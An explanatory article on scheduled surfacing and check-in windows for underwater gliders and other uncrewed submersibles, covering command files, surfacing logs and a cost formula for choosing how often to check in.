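# Scheduled surfacing, check-in windows and rendezvous for underwater vehicles

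## Why underwater vehicles lose contact and how they regain it

An underwater vehicle is an uncrewed submersible that works without a tether. Navies call it an unmanned underwater vehicle (UUV), and scientists call it an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV). Oceanographers send them out for months at a time to measure temperature, salinity and oxygen. Navies have a much wider range of uses for them. The missions that RAND, an American research institute, examined for the US Navy in 2009 include hunting mines, collecting intelligence, tracking submarines and striking targets at short notice.

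For most of a mission, nobody can reach the vehicle. A pilot on shore gives it a route, it dives, and the pilot finds out what happened when it next surfaces. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Northwest's yanked ocean observatories start to return to sea* (2026), a vehicle that scientists launched off Newport, Oregon, in the summer of 2026 dives as deep as 3,000 feet (about 900 meters) and surfaces three times a day to send its data by satellite and collect new instructions. Each surfacing is a check-in window, a planned period in which the vehicle can send reports and receive orders. In the gap between windows, no orders get through and the vehicle follows its default behavior, which is usually to carry on with its last instructions.

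Underwater vehicles lose contact because seawater conducts electricity, and conductors absorb radio waves. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) explains that the skin depth, the distance over which a wave fades to about 37 percent of its strength, is inversely proportional to the square root of the frequency. At 10 kilohertz it is about 2.5 meters, which lets navies send slow, one-way messages to submarines from enormous antennas on land. Satellite navigation and satellite telephones work above one gigahertz, where the skin depth is about a centimeter. *Low-Complexity RSS-based Underwater Localization with Unknown Transmit Power* (2026) reports that Wi-Fi signals, in the same part of the spectrum, lose up to 1,000 decibels per meter of seawater. A submerged vehicle therefore has no satellite fix and must estimate its position from its own motion, with an error that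 grows the longer it stays down. Sound travels farther through seawater, but communication by sound is slow. *Towards a Connected Heterogeneous All-Medium Integrated Network (CHAIN)*, by Haigh, Rajbhandari and colleagues (2026), puts underwater acoustic links at kilobits per second over tens of kilometers, with a delay of 0.67 seconds per kilometer, so a question and its answer over 10 kilometers spend more than 13 seconds in transit. Lower-frequency sound can carry data hundreds of kilometers, but at a still lower rate.

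### Types of vehicle

A glider is a slow underwater vehicle that moves by changing its buoyancy. To rise, it pumps oil into a bladder outside its pressure hull, which slightly increases its volume but not its mass. When the oil flows back, it sinks. Wings turn part of this vertical motion into forward motion, so the glider follows a sawtooth path. Rudnick, Davis and Sherman (2016), in *Spray Underwater Glider Operations*, describe a typical dive of their own model, Spray, as taking six hours to reach 1,000 meters and return, while moving 6 kilometers forward. That is about a quarter of a meter per second, or half a knot. Many ocean currents are faster than this and carry the glider with them.

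Propeller-driven vehicles are the type most people picture, shaped like a torpedo with a motor at the back. They survey the seabed, inspect structures and look for mines at 3 to 5 knots, and most return within hours or a few days. Their endurance is short because they travel fast. Scripps Institution of Oceanography, the San Diego laboratory behind the Spray glider, says that the glider's range falls roughly with the square of its speed, and the same drag acts on anything that moves through water. Some propeller-driven designs cruise slowly and last for weeks or months. Depth ratings range from about 100 meters for small models to 11,000 meters for Deep Venture, a research vehicle covered in Ocean News & Technology's *Deep Venture AUV Reaches Full Ocean Depth In WHOI-JPL Collaboration* (2026).

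Extra-large uncrewed underwater vehicles (XLUUVs) are the largest class, roughly the size of a small submarine. Boeing's Echo Voyager, the prototype for the US Navy's Orca, is 51 feet (about 16 meters) long. Boeing gives it a range of about 6,500 nautical miles, which takes three months to cover at 3 knots. It runs on batteries and recharges them with diesel generators. The generators need air, so the vehicle has to surface every few days even when no one needs to contact it.

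| Type | Usual speed | Time at sea | Depth | Distance covered in a six-hour gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glider | about 0.5 knot | 1 to 6 months | 200 to 1,500 m, by model | 5 to 6 km |
| Propeller-driven survey vehicle | 3 to 5 knots | hours to a few days | about 100 to 6,000 m, rarely more | 33 to 56 km |
| XLUUV | about 3 knots | months | to about 3,300 m (Echo Voyager) | about 33 km |

The last column matters when setting a schedule, because after six hours without contact a glider is still within sight of where it dived, while an XLUUV may have crossed a strait or entered another country's waters.

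### Regaining contact

A vehicle can regain contact in three ways, most commonly by surfacing. It raises an antenna above the water, gets a position fix from satellites and exchanges messages. Most gliders send and receive these messages through Iridium, a satellite network with worldwide coverage. Scripps lists the Spray glider's link at about 100 bytes per second, which is slower than many acoustic modems over a few kilometers, but the link can connect a vehicle anywhere on the ocean's surface to operators on land.

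A vehicle can also enter a dock, a fixed station that recharges it and gives it a fast data link, as in the seabed trials of *Docking and Persistent Operations for a Resident Underwater Vehicle* (2026). Or it can stay submerged and send its messages by sound to a gateway, a buoy or surface vehicle that relays them by radio. Gliders can also relay messages, but more slowly. Marine Technology Reporter's *Teledyne Demonstrates Autonomous Systems for Anti-Submarine Warfare in the North Atlantic* (2026) describes a January 2026 demonstration off Iceland in which a glider collected data by sound from a seabed device and later sent them by satellite to control centers in Iceland and Britain. A meeting of this kind at a set place and time is called a rendezvous. It saves the vehicle a trip to the surface, but both parties have to be in the right place, and one of them may have been navigating for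 hours without a satellite fix.

Once contact exists, a human can do four things with it.

Operators use contact to read the vehicle's reports on its position, measurements, remaining battery and any faults. They also use it to retask the vehicle, which means changing its route, sampling or goal while it is at sea. Hydro International's *Slocum Gliders Make Historic Voyages* describes how a Rutgers University team did this repeatedly in spring 2008, on a 2,600-kilometer run from New Jersey toward Halifax. At successive surfacings, the team steered its glider into the Gulf Stream to be carried north, and then into a ring of water that had spun off the stream and carried the glider onto the Canadian shelf.

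A recall orders the vehicle to break off and return, or to wait for pickup. An abort is an emergency end to the mission, and it is the only one of the four actions that the vehicle can trigger alone. A person who wants to abort the mission has to wait for a check-in window. Rudnick and colleagues pilot the Spray glider through a web page that queues each command until the glider next surfaces, which it typically does every three to six hours. A pilot who notices a mistake just after a dive begins therefore cannot correct it until the dive ends. The vehicle has to handle anything more urgent by itself, following rules written before launch.

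Contact does not guarantee control either. Redwing, a glider that set out in October 2025 to make the first trip around the world by an autonomous underwater vehicle, sent its pilot an abort alert on 16 January 2026. It had surfaced unexpectedly and could not dive again, probably because a large animal had struck it and damaged the buoyancy system. Satellites could still reach it at the surface, but a glider cannot steer without diving, so its pilots could not bring it home. According to Rutgers University Center for Ocean Observing Leadership's *Redwing recovery*, the glider drifted across the Atlantic for four months while students and ocean modelers forecast its path, until a passing research yacht picked it up on 19 May.

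### Stommel's article and the first gliders

The pattern of diving, surfacing, reporting and receiving orders appeared in print before any glider could follow it. *The Slocum Mission* (Stommel, 1989), an article in the magazine *Oceanography* by a leading physical oceanographer, presents an engineering proposal as science fiction. Its narrator is a scientist looking back from about 2021 on a career at a glider control center. In the story, about 1,000 gliders, called Slocums after the first person to sail around the world alone, roam the oceans at half a knot, powered by the temperature difference between warm surface water and cold deep water. Each one surfaces about six times a day, sends its measurements by satellite and receives steering instructions for the next dives. The satellite also gives its position, so the controllers can tell how far the current has pushed it, and a course-correction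 algorithm resets its autopilot.

The article also has a good early example of retasking. The first of the imaginary gliders is on a routine crossing of the Atlantic when it runs into a rotating lens of salty Mediterranean water. Because the glider reports during its mission and not only at the end, the controllers can drop the planned route to follow the eddy. They lose the eddy after three revolutions, then find it again with help from modelers who predict its drift from the data already sent.

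Accounts differ on who thought of the glider first. Scripps credits Stommel with the idea of a winged vehicle driven by buoyancy. Hydro International traces the design to an entry dated 2 February 1986 in the laboratory notebook of Doug Webb, an engineer who had spent 20 years at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution. The notebook has the earlier date, but Webb and Stommel were neighbors who worked on the project together, so it may not be possible to divide the credit clearly.

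Working gliders came about a decade after the article. The US Navy's research office paid for three designs in parallel: Slocum from Webb's company, Spray from Scripps and Woods Hole, and Seaglider from the University of Washington. Webb's company had flown test models in 1991 and took a battery-powered Slocum to sea off New Jersey in July 1998. In August 1999 a Spray held its position over a submarine canyon in Monterey Bay, California, for 11 days, profiling the water about every 90 minutes. By August 2003, 15 gliders were working in the bay at once. The following year a Spray became the first autonomous underwater vehicle to cross the Gulf Stream underwater, according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Underwater Robot Makes History Crossing Gulf Stream*.

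Stommel got a surprising amount right, including the gliders' speed of half a knot. His six surfacings a day fall within the range in the University of Washington Applied Physics Laboratory's *SGX documentation* (2024), the user guide for the current Seaglider, which lists three dives a day in weak currents and about eight in strong ones. He was wrong about power. The first working gliders ran on batteries, and most still do, although a Slocum with a wax-filled thermal engine later covered 3,000 kilometers in the Caribbean. He was also optimistic about how quickly a glider could circle the globe. The winner of the round-the-world race in his article finishes in 708 days, whereas Teledyne Marine's *Sentinel Flight Data*, the plan for Redwing's voyage, allowed 1,553.

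### Fresh orders against exposure

More check-in windows give the vehicle newer orders and a more recent estimate of its position. They also increase its exposure, the time in which someone or something can detect the vehicle, its antenna or its transmission.

The drawbacks of surfacing depend on the mission. A research glider that profiles the full depth has to climb to the surface anyway to complete its measurements, so making contact takes little more than some minutes afloat and the energy for the call. The risk it faces there is mostly from accidents. Scripps mentions a Spray glider that was run over by a surface vessel but kept communicating because it carries a second antenna in its other wing. A covert vehicle may have no reason to surface except to communicate, and its main danger is counter-detection, its discovery by the side it is trying to avoid. One discovery can end the mission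 and reveal that it was taking place. *A Beacon Based Solution for Autonomous UUVs GNSS-Denied Stealthy Navigation* (2026) considers a case close to the extreme, in which the vehicles of a surveillance fleet cannot surface even for a position fix and must navigate with the help of acoustic beacons.

The harm from a long gap in contact varies just as much. A vehicle measuring salinity along a line can usually work from yesterday's instructions, and if they are out of date, the result is a wasted dive. When a vehicle is following something that moves, or carrying a weapon near people whose status may change, an order can go out of date in minutes.

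Every check-in window exposes the vehicle, even if it brings no new orders. Darvariu, Reed and colleagues (2026) report in *Online Navigation Planning for Long-term Autonomous Operation of Underwater Gliders* that pilots cannot attend every surfacing when a glider comes up several times a day for months, and that several transfers in a row commonly fail in bad weather. The glider then dives on the last instructions it received, which may be badly out of date. They used software on shore to compute a new heading at each surfacing, and it steered gliders through about three months and 1,000 kilometers of the North Sea. An extra window can update a glider's orders only if such software or an available pilot provides new ones.

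## What happens during one surfacing

Every check-in starts when the vehicle calls a computer on shore. The vehicle's design determines what people there can do before the next dive. A Seaglider collects a file of orders the pilot has left for it. A Slocum opens a live prompt where the pilot can type. A long-range vehicle from MBARI, the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute in California, takes short commands and works through them in a queue.

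### From the climb to the next dive

In the sample mission in the manufacturer's field manual, Teledyne Webb Research's *Slocum Glider Operators Guidebook* (2010), the Slocum glider surfaces with its ballast pump fully extended and its nose 26 degrees up. Seaglider's software starts its final approach at a depth the pilot chooses, which is 3 meters in the example in the University of Washington Applied Physics Laboratory's *Parameter Reference Manual* (2021). The software uses the glider's vertical speed to calculate how many more samples will cover the remaining water, takes up to 50 of them, and then begins the surface maneuver. The last few samples are sometimes taken in air.

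A floating glider barely rises above the water, so it has to lift its antenna. Seaglider tips its nose down until the antenna mast on its tail stands up. Slocum pumps air from its hull into a bladder in the tail, which raises the antenna in its fin. Spray rolls to lift the wing that holds its antenna.

The position fix comes before the call, and the software uses it to estimate the current. Seaglider takes a second fix just before it dives, because it drifts during the call. It counts a waypoint as reached when it comes within 2 kilometers, but according to the *Mid-survey Piloting Guide*, a set of notes for pilots, a glider that surfaces inside this circle and drifts out of it during the call will go back for the same waypoint. It may then overshoot because it is so close.

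Next the glider dials through Iridium. If the call fails, Seaglider waits for the satellites to move and tries again; the manual's example settings are a 60-second wait and a maximum of five calls. Failed calls are common. In a surface log from Rutgers University (2025), a Slocum glider called ru39 had dialed 3,848 times and connected 3,284 times.

Once connected, Seaglider always downloads its command file first. It then downloads other control files and sends the data from the dive last, so a connection that drops halfway is more likely to interrupt the data transfer than the delivery of the pilot's instructions. On Slocum, the pilot or a script on shore selects what to transfer first.

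### Seaglider: a file left on shore

Seaglider's shore computer is called the basestation. The *Seaglider Basestation Users Guide* (2016) from Kongsberg, a company that made the glider, explains that each Seaglider has its own user name and password on the basestation and can read and write only in its own directory. The pilot can edit four text files in that directory at any time between surfacings. The command file (cmdfile) sets the depth, angle and speed of the dive. Another file lists waypoints, a third sets when the instruments take samples, and the fourth, pdoscmds.bat, holds commands for the glider's operating system. The glider logs in, fetches the files and follows them. The pilot doesn't need to be awake for this, but the basestation can send an email or text message with the glider's position and state.

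A command file can be two lines long. The line `$D_TGT,500` makes the glider turn from dive to climb at 500 meters. The final line holds a directive that determines whether the glider dives again or stays at the surface. Seaglider's software has a diving state for repeating dives and a recovery state, in which the glider floats and calls the basestation at regular intervals, sending a new position each time and checking for instructions.

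`$GO` leaves the glider in its current state. `$RESUME` starts it diving again from recovery. `$QUIT` moves it to recovery, so this is the directive for recalling the glider when a ship is on its way.

| State when the directive arrives | `$GO` | `$RESUME` | `$QUIT` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diving | keeps diving | keeps diving | goes to recovery |
| Recovery | stays in recovery | starts diving | stays in recovery |

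In recovery, the glider sleeps between calls for the number of minutes the pilot sets with `$T_RSLEEP`. Each call adds about two minutes, so a setting of 10 gives a call roughly every 12 minutes. The pilot can then change something, see the result and change it again within half an hour, which is impossible during dives of several hours.

`$GO` and `$RESUME` have the same effect on a glider that is already diving, so it is easy to leave the wrong one in the file. *Piloting Parameters*, another Seaglider guide, warns that errors can move the glider to recovery regardless of the directive. The glider then waits at the surface for a human to look at the problem if the file ends in `$GO`, but an old `$RESUME` sends it down again on the next call with the fault unexamined. `$GO` is therefore the only one of the three directives that is safe to leave in the file. Operating-system commands carry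 a similar risk because their file stays on the basestation for the next login unless the pilot deletes it or sets the basestation to delete it.

### Slocum: a live prompt

The Slocum glider's instructions are also text files, but the working copies are stored on the glider. A main mission file lists behaviors such as following waypoints, diving and surfacing, and smaller files hold their settings. The *Slocum Glider Pilot Reference* from SWFSC, a US government fisheries laboratory, lists one file for the waypoints, one for the shape of the dive, one for each sensor and several for surfacing.

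A mission usually has several surfacing rules, each with its own trigger and its own waiting time. The sample mission from Teledyne Webb Research, which sends a glider around a box with sides of about 200 meters, has five:

| Reason for surfacing | Wait for a keystroke | If nobody types |
|---|---|---|
| No contact for 20 minutes | 300 seconds | dive again |
| No waypoints left | 180 seconds | end the mission |
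| Dive cycle ended early, for instance after a bad altimeter reading | 15 seconds | dive again |
| Reached a waypoint | 300 seconds | dive again |
| Request from the science computer | 300 seconds | dive again |

When the call connects, the glider prints a status report, a menu and a countdown to its next dive. The pilot can press Control-R to resume the mission and dive at once, or Control-C to end the mission and get a command prompt called GliderDos. Control-E adds five minutes at the surface. Control-F makes the glider re-read its settings files. The H key makes it hang up and call back after a chosen number of minutes, on its main number or an alternate one. Other keys request data, list device warnings and run a single GliderDos command without ending the mission.

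Pilots press Control-F to retask a glider. In another log from Rutgers University (2025), ru39 called at 01:41 on 25 October 2025 while heading for a waypoint 2.6 kilometers to the south. Its pilot sent seven files totaling 6.5 kilobytes, which took just under a minute, and pressed Control-F. The glider printed each new setting, including a list of 21 waypoints, and selected a target 6.2 kilometers to the east-southeast, less than two minutes after it had connected. The software also added five minutes to the countdown to give the pilot time to check the files.

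### One surfacing, line by line

The May log from Rutgers University records a more ordinary check-in. Ru39 surfaced off New Jersey on 17 May 2025, about 21.5 hours into a mission. The table covers the log from the connection to the next dive, omitting repeated lines.

| Time | Line in the log (shortened) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 14:32:26 | `Carrier Detect found` | The shore computer has detected the glider's call. |
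| | `DR Location: 3921.610 N -7404.199 E` | Estimated position: 39° 21.6′ north, 74° 4.2′ west. It matches the satellite fix because the fix has just replaced the estimate. |
| | `GPS Invalid: 3920.603 N -7402.801 E` | A position that the software rejected, 2.7 kilometers from the accepted one. |
| | `GPS Location: … 47.535 secs ago` | The accepted fix, taken before the call. |
| | `m_battery=14.205`, `m_coulomb_amphr_total=146.5` | Battery voltage, and amp-hours used. The capacity, given later in the log, is 225, so about 65 percent has gone. |
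| | `m_leakdetect_voltage=2.5`, `m_vacuum=8.04` | Leak detector, and the vacuum in the hull in inches of mercury. A falling vacuum would suggest a leak. It rises to 8.66 during the call, probably because the pump is still moving air into the tail bladder. |
| | `m_iridium_attempt_num=1` | The call connected at the first attempt. |
| | `m_water_vx=-0.009`, `m_water_vy=0.018` | Estimated current, about 2 centimeters per second. |
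| | `ABORT HISTORY: total since reset: 4` | Four earlier missions ended in an abort. The most recent was the day before. |
| | `not found>*.ma<` | A search on the shore computer for new settings files found none to send. |
| 14:33:02 | `Because:no comms for a while` | The rule that brought the glider up: too long without contact. |
| | `Range: 8572m, Bearing: 306deg, Age: 21:31h:m` | The next waypoint is 8.6 kilometers to the northwest and has been the target for 21 and a half hours. |
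| | `Time until diving is: 515 secs` | The glider will dive in eight and a half minutes if nobody types. |
| 14:33:25 | `s -num=4 *.sbd *.tbd …` | A request for the four newest files of several types. |
| 14:33:34 to 14:37:53 | `Starting zModem transfer` | Five files, 34 kilobytes in total, at about 130 bytes per second. |
| 14:38:15 | `Time until diving is: 598 secs` | The countdown has restarted after the transfer. |
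| | `^W` | The pilot asks for the device report. It lists no errors and 64 warnings, 62 of them from the GPS receiver. |
| | `I heard a character ('CR'), but not the right one` | Someone has pressed Enter, which has no function in this menu. |
| 14:39:16 | `User typed Control-R, resuming` | The pilot sends the glider down. |
| 14:39:29 | `LOG FILE` | The software has finished its housekeeping and is starting a new log for the next dive. |

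The glider was connected for just under seven minutes. The pilot read the data and device report, found nothing that needed changing, left the orders as they were and pressed one key. Without that keystroke, ru39 would have floated for almost nine more minutes before the countdown ran out, so the pilot cut its exposure at the surface by roughly half.

### MBARI: short commands in a queue

MBARI's propeller-driven long-range vehicle carries a library of mission scripts. An order only has to name a script and change some of its values, so it can fit on one line. A typical order from 18 November 2025 sets the latitude and longitude at which the vehicle should hold its position, and ends in "run" (MBARI, 2025). A Slocum pilot would normally send a whole waypoint file to do this.

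Longer orders arrive in parts. In June 2019, according to a log from MBARI (2019), the vehicle received the second of two numbered parts with the same identifying code. The order limited the vehicle to dives of 5 meters within a circle of 50-meter radius, and the software put the order in the "ASAP" queue.

The scripts contain some checks of their own. Another log from MBARI (2025) shows that on 5 June 2025 operators restarted the queue and, 22 seconds later, ordered a test of the vehicle's ballast and trim. They sent the orders over an internet link while the vehicle was managing its connection to a dock, but the commands have the same form as those used at sea. The script would have aborted the test if the target depth, set at 35 meters, had exceeded the limit of 52 meters. It also includes a step to check for more instructions before the vehicle submerges.

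Other scripts share a module for making contact. A June 2025 log from MBARI (2025) shows a position-holding mission loading one called NeedComms. There is also a default check-in mission. A log from MBARI (2025) shows that on 9 May 2025, when this mission had been running for almost 25 minutes, operators sent three short orders in about half a minute. The last order marked the buoyancy system as faulty. This is close to a live session, although each order is complete in itself and nobody has to work through a menu.

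### Live sessions against queued orders

**Staffing.** A live prompt is useful only if someone is there to use it, and pilots cannot attend every surfacing of a mission that lasts for months. To help with this, Slocum's shore software provides scripts, audio alarms and email from the glider (Teledyne Webb Research, *Dock Server User Guide*, 2009). Seaglider needs a pilot only at some point between two surfacings, so one person can look after several gliders during office hours, unless one has an emergency at night.

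Scripts save labor but cannot adapt to situations they were not written for. In March 2022, Rutgers University (2022) logged a glider at the GliderDos prompt after an abort, receiving what looks like scripted text. The text began with a filler phrase to use up time while the glider printed its status report. The glider rejected the phrase as a bad command, then accepted a GPS setting and a command to hang up for 30 minutes. Four years later, Rutgers University (2026) logged nearly the same text reaching a glider called sbu01. This glider was still in a mission, so it had the surface menu open, where every GliderDos command needs an exclamation mark in front. The software read a "t", which was not on the menu, and discarded the characters after it. This went on for over four minutes, until the glider ended the call to get a new position fix without any of the commands having taken effect.

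**Delay.** A Seaglider downloads its orders before it sends its data, so what it finds on one dive normally can't change the next. If it crosses an eddy on dive 10, it begins dive 11 on orders that the pilot wrote without knowing about the eddy. The pilot reads the data during dive 11, and the new orders apply from dive 12. A Slocum pilot at the terminal can read the data from dive 10 and change dive 11, but the glider has to float while the pilot reads and decides. A Seaglider pilot who expects something interesting can do the same by leaving `$QUIT` in the file beforehand, which holds the glider at the surface until the pilot replaces it with `$RESUME`.

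Slocum pilots do not always use this advantage. In the October retasking, the new files went to the glider before anyone asked for the data from the latest dive, so the pilot had probably prepared them in advance, as a Seaglider pilot would.

**Room for error.** A live session is short and runs against a countdown. The pilot may have to choose in the middle of the night between Control-C, which ends the mission, and Control-R, which starts a dive. But the glider prints back what it has loaded while there is still time to correct it. Queued orders allow hours for checking, and a colleague can read them too. However, the glider may collect a mistake when nobody is watching, and the pilot gets confirmation late. Seaglider reports its settings in each dive's log, so the pilot may not see a wrong value until the glider has flown a dive with it.

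For routine surveys, the queue seems the better choice because most surfacings need no decision and the pilot's time is scarce. The live prompt is worth the pilot's time when a mission is just starting, something has broken, or the glider is following a moving feature.

### When no new order arrives

In ordinary operation, all three vehicles continue if they receive no new instructions from shore. Slocum's countdown runs out and the glider dives. Seaglider reads the same command file as last time, ending in `$GO`, and dives. MBARI's vehicle continues its mission or its queue. Anyone who wants something else to happen has to intervene before the window closes.

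This default is practical because most check-ins, like the one in May, require no changes, and a glider that stopped whenever its pilot was busy would use much of its battery drifting. The default also means that a series of successful check-ins is not evidence that anyone was supervising the vehicle, because the logs of an attended and an unattended surfacing can differ by a single keystroke.

The designs differ more after a fault. Seaglider's recovery state holds the glider at the surface until a pilot commands it to resume work. MBARI's vehicle stops executing commands from its queue. A log from MBARI (2025) records that a control-surface servo failed on 5 May 2025 and that the software paused the queue a quarter of a second later. An operator can restart the queue with the command "schedule resume".

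A Slocum glider can be set to start a new mission after a fault without waiting for a pilot. On 17 August 2020 a glider called ud_134 aborted its mission because of an error in its GPS receiver, and it called shore 20 minutes later. The log (Rutgers University, 2020) shows it at the GliderDos prompt, set to start the next mission in its sequence after 900 seconds without a keystroke. A pilot answered, spent about 19 minutes fetching 119 kilobytes of data, sent a new surfacing file, tested the salinity and temperature sensor and had the glider call back in three minutes. If nobody had answered, the glider would have been due to start the next mission after 15 minutes, with no human having looked at the fault. The timer's setting therefore matters when judging whether a schedule gives enough human control.

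### Mistakes in the files

Because the vehicle carries on by default, a mistake in a file can last for a whole gap between surfacings or longer. Some mistakes are easy to notice, such as the one behind the abort that ru39 reported in May. A surfacing rule called for a thruster, which the glider did not have, and the software stopped the mission at 13:55 on 16 May. According to the mission clock in the next day's log, the replacement mission started at about 17:00, from a file with a slightly different name, so the interruption lasted around three hours.

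Missing settings are harder to see. If a Slocum mission file leaves one out, the software uses the default from a master list, according to *TWR AUV Course notes 2010* (2010), from a training course on the glider. The mission runs normally, but with a value that nobody chose. Comments in the files can also mislead. The opening notes of Teledyne Webb Research's sample mission give the limit for surfacing without contact as an hour, but the actual setting is 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes. The surfacing file on ud_134 sets a pitch of 0.453786 radians, which is 26 degrees, but the note beside it reads "30 degrees". Neither error would endanger a glider, but a pilot who trusted the note on the time limit would expect the wrong schedule.

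Commands that control the glider's basic functions are riskier. The University of Washington Applied Physics Laboratory's *RevE software notes*, on Seaglider's electronics, list a command that deliberately sinks the glider by pitching it fully forward and opening a valve, and this command requires confirmation. The command that changes the processor's clock speed, as listed, does not require confirmation, though the notes warn that a wrong value could leave the glider inoperative.

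Automatic checks only catch values outside a limit that somebody has chosen. The sample Slocum mission aborts if the next waypoint is more than 3 kilometers away, which would catch many typing errors in a coordinate. Ru39's waypoint in May was 8.6 kilometers away, so its pilots must have raised that limit or switched it off, as they would have to for any long leg at sea. The glider would then accept a wrong waypoint within the new limit and steer for it until a pilot noticed the error and sent a correction at a later surfacing.

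## How often to check in

For most gliders, the length of a dive sets the gap between check-in windows. A Seaglider pilot chooses a depth and a duration for each dive, and the software calculates the vertical speed. According to the University of Washington Applied Physics Laboratory's manual, the software doubles the depth, because the glider goes down and comes back up, and divides by the time. The manual's example settings are 990 meters and 330 minutes, which works out to 198,000 centimeters in 19,800 seconds, or 10 centimeters per second. *Piloting Rules-of-thumb* (2024), a set of notes from Seaglider training, recommends a depth in meters of three times the dive time in minutes, which always gives this speed.

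A day has room for 4.4 dives of 330 minutes, but pumping at the bottom and calling at the surface take extra time, so the pilot gets about four windows a day. Dives to 500 meters at the same speed take 167 minutes and allow about eight windows.

### How long an order waits

An order that a pilot writes at a random moment waits half the time between check-ins on average, and the full time at worst. For the 330-minute dive, that is 165 minutes on average and 330 at worst. The true worst case is a little longer because dives can run late. Seaglider has a separate time limit for the whole dive, 375 minutes in the manual's example, and starts its climb once half of that has passed, whatever its depth. Anyone promising a maximum delay should use this limit instead of the planned time.

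The average wait for the next surfacing is half the gap between surfacings only if the gaps are equal. If they alternate between 2 and 10 hours, the vehicle surfaces as often as it would on a six-hour schedule, but a random moment is five times as likely to fall in a long gap as in a short one, so the average wait rises from 3 hours to 4 hours and 20 minutes. Bunching the check-in windows into office hours also lengthens the average wait, though this matters less if the pilots write all their orders then too.

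Responding to something the vehicle has found takes longer still. The vehicle waits half a gap on average before it can report the find. Because Seaglider downloads its orders first, it normally receives the pilot's response a full gap after that. The total delay is one and a half gaps on average (8.25 hours) and two gaps at worst (11 hours).

The *Mid-survey Piloting Guide* instructs pilots to plan command files two dives ahead. In its example, a glider that surfaces every five hours is expected to reach water shallower than 1,000 meters at about 03:00. The dive that takes it there begins at 22:00, so the pilot must put a file with a shallower target depth on the basestation before then. The guide also recommends checking the seabed along the route 24 to 48 hours ahead.

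### What sets the interval

Depth sets the length of a dive, but a pilot can also lengthen the gap between calls without changing the dive. The setting `$CALL_NDIVES` is the number of dives between calls, and a value of 3 lengthens the gap to about 16.5 hours. The glider still surfaces and takes a satellite fix after every dive. Another setting, `$N_NOSURFACE`, makes the glider finish some dives below the surface. At −3, the glider surfaces only after every third dive. This reduces its exposure at the surface much further, but it also loses two out of three position fixes.

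The energy and time a check-in window takes depend on where the vehicle works. Apart from acoustic instruments, a glider's main energy draw is its pump, which it has to run on every dive whether or not it checks in. A vehicle surveying the seabed has to stop work to check in. If it climbs and descends at 1 meter per second, the round trip from 3,000 meters takes 100 minutes, not counting time spent exchanging messages. An XLUUV can check in with little extra energy or time whenever it surfaces to run its generators.

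Position error also limits the time between check-ins. If the software's estimate of the current is wrong by 10 centimeters per second, a glider will be 2 kilometers off after a 330-minute dive, which is the radius within which Seaglider counts a waypoint as reached. In general, if the mission can tolerate an error E and the error grows at speed v, the vehicle needs a fix at least every E/v.

Fast-changing currents also shorten the interval between check-ins. *Synchronous-Clock Range-Angle Relative Acoustic Navigation* (2021) describes a shore-based system that used ocean models to predict gliders' paths between surfacings and corrected the predictions with each new satellite fix. In trials in Buzzards Bay, Massachusetts, in March 2006, it coordinated the gliders well in weak tides but much worse in strong ones. In many places the tide turns about every six hours, so the current may be close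 to reversing by the end of a 330-minute dive.

A five-hour surfacing cycle does not fit into a pilot's working day. In the guide's example, the glider surfaces at 2 a.m., 7 a.m., noon and 5 p.m. Hawaii time, and the times shift the next day. A pilot may therefore check on the glider much less often than it makes contact.

The guide's pilots deal with this by using the `$N_DIVES` setting to limit how many dives the glider may make. If the limit is 40, a pilot who is happy with the glider raises it to 50 at around dive 38. If nobody does, the glider stops diving after dive 40 and calls repeatedly from the surface. At five hours a dive, each extension of 10 dives adds about two days. A limit like this is useful in any schedule that otherwise continues by default.

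### A formula for the interval

Suppose that each surfacing costs c, which includes energy, lost working time and any risk of detection. Trouble arises at random, λ times an hour on average, and each hour that it goes uncorrected costs k. If the vehicle surfaces every T hours, surfacing costs c/T per hour. Trouble lasts half a gap on average before the next window, so it costs λkT/2 per hour. The total is:

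hourly cost = c/T + λkT/2

A longer gap makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The slope of the total is −c/T² + λk/2, and setting this to zero gives the cheapest gap:

T = √(2c/λk)

If we measure losses in surfacings (c = 1), trouble arises once every 100 hours on average (λ = 0.01), and an hour of uncorrected trouble is as bad as two surfacings (k = 2), then T = √(2/0.02) = √100 = 10 hours.

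| Gap | Surfacing cost per hour | Trouble cost per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 hours | 0.400 | 0.025 | 0.425 |
| 5 hours | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 10 hours | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 20 hours | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| 40 hours | 0.025 | 0.400 | 0.425 |

If the penalty for each surfacing becomes four times as large, the best gap only doubles, to 20 hours, because it grows with the square root of the penalty. In the table, a gap half or twice the ideal length adds just 25 percent to the total. Hardly anyone knows λ accurately for a new vehicle in unfamiliar water, but an estimate that is wrong by a factor of four makes the gap wrong by only a factor of two, and so adds the same 25 percent.

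A glider cannot surface in the middle of a dive, so the pilot has to round the formula's interval to a whole number of dives. With 330-minute dives, these numbers favor calling after every second dive, which has a penalty of 0.201 per hour, compared with 0.237 for calling after every dive.

The formula comes from inspection theory, which deals with equipment whose failures go unnoticed until someone tests it, such as a missile in storage. Kamins (1960), in the RAND study *Determining Checkout Intervals for Systems Subject to Random Failures*, looked for the testing interval that gave military systems the most readiness for the money. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published a more general model in 1963, which Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, describe as the most famous in the field. It assigns a cost to each check and to each hour of undetected failure, and is used to find the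 schedule of checks with the lowest expected total cost. The model assumes that checks take no time, never miss a failure and do no damage.

Nakagawa's textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* gives the square-root formula in its chapter "Inspection Policies", as an approximation for checks at equal intervals. Nakagawa also notes that the same formula can be used to work out how often a shopkeeper should reorder stock, with placing an order corresponding to a check and storing goods to leaving a failure undetected.

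### Where the formula fails

The approximation needs λT to be small, meaning that trouble is unlikely in any single gap. When trouble arises at a constant rate, *Inspection Policies* gives an exact condition for the lowest total cost up to the first discovery of trouble:

e^(λT) − (1 + λT) = λc/k

In the example this gives 9.8 hours instead of 10. A mission that continues after each correction needs a different condition, for the lowest cost per hour. If the correction itself is free, it is:

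1 − (1 + λT)e^(−λT) = λc/k

This gives 10.3 hours. No pilot would care about the difference.

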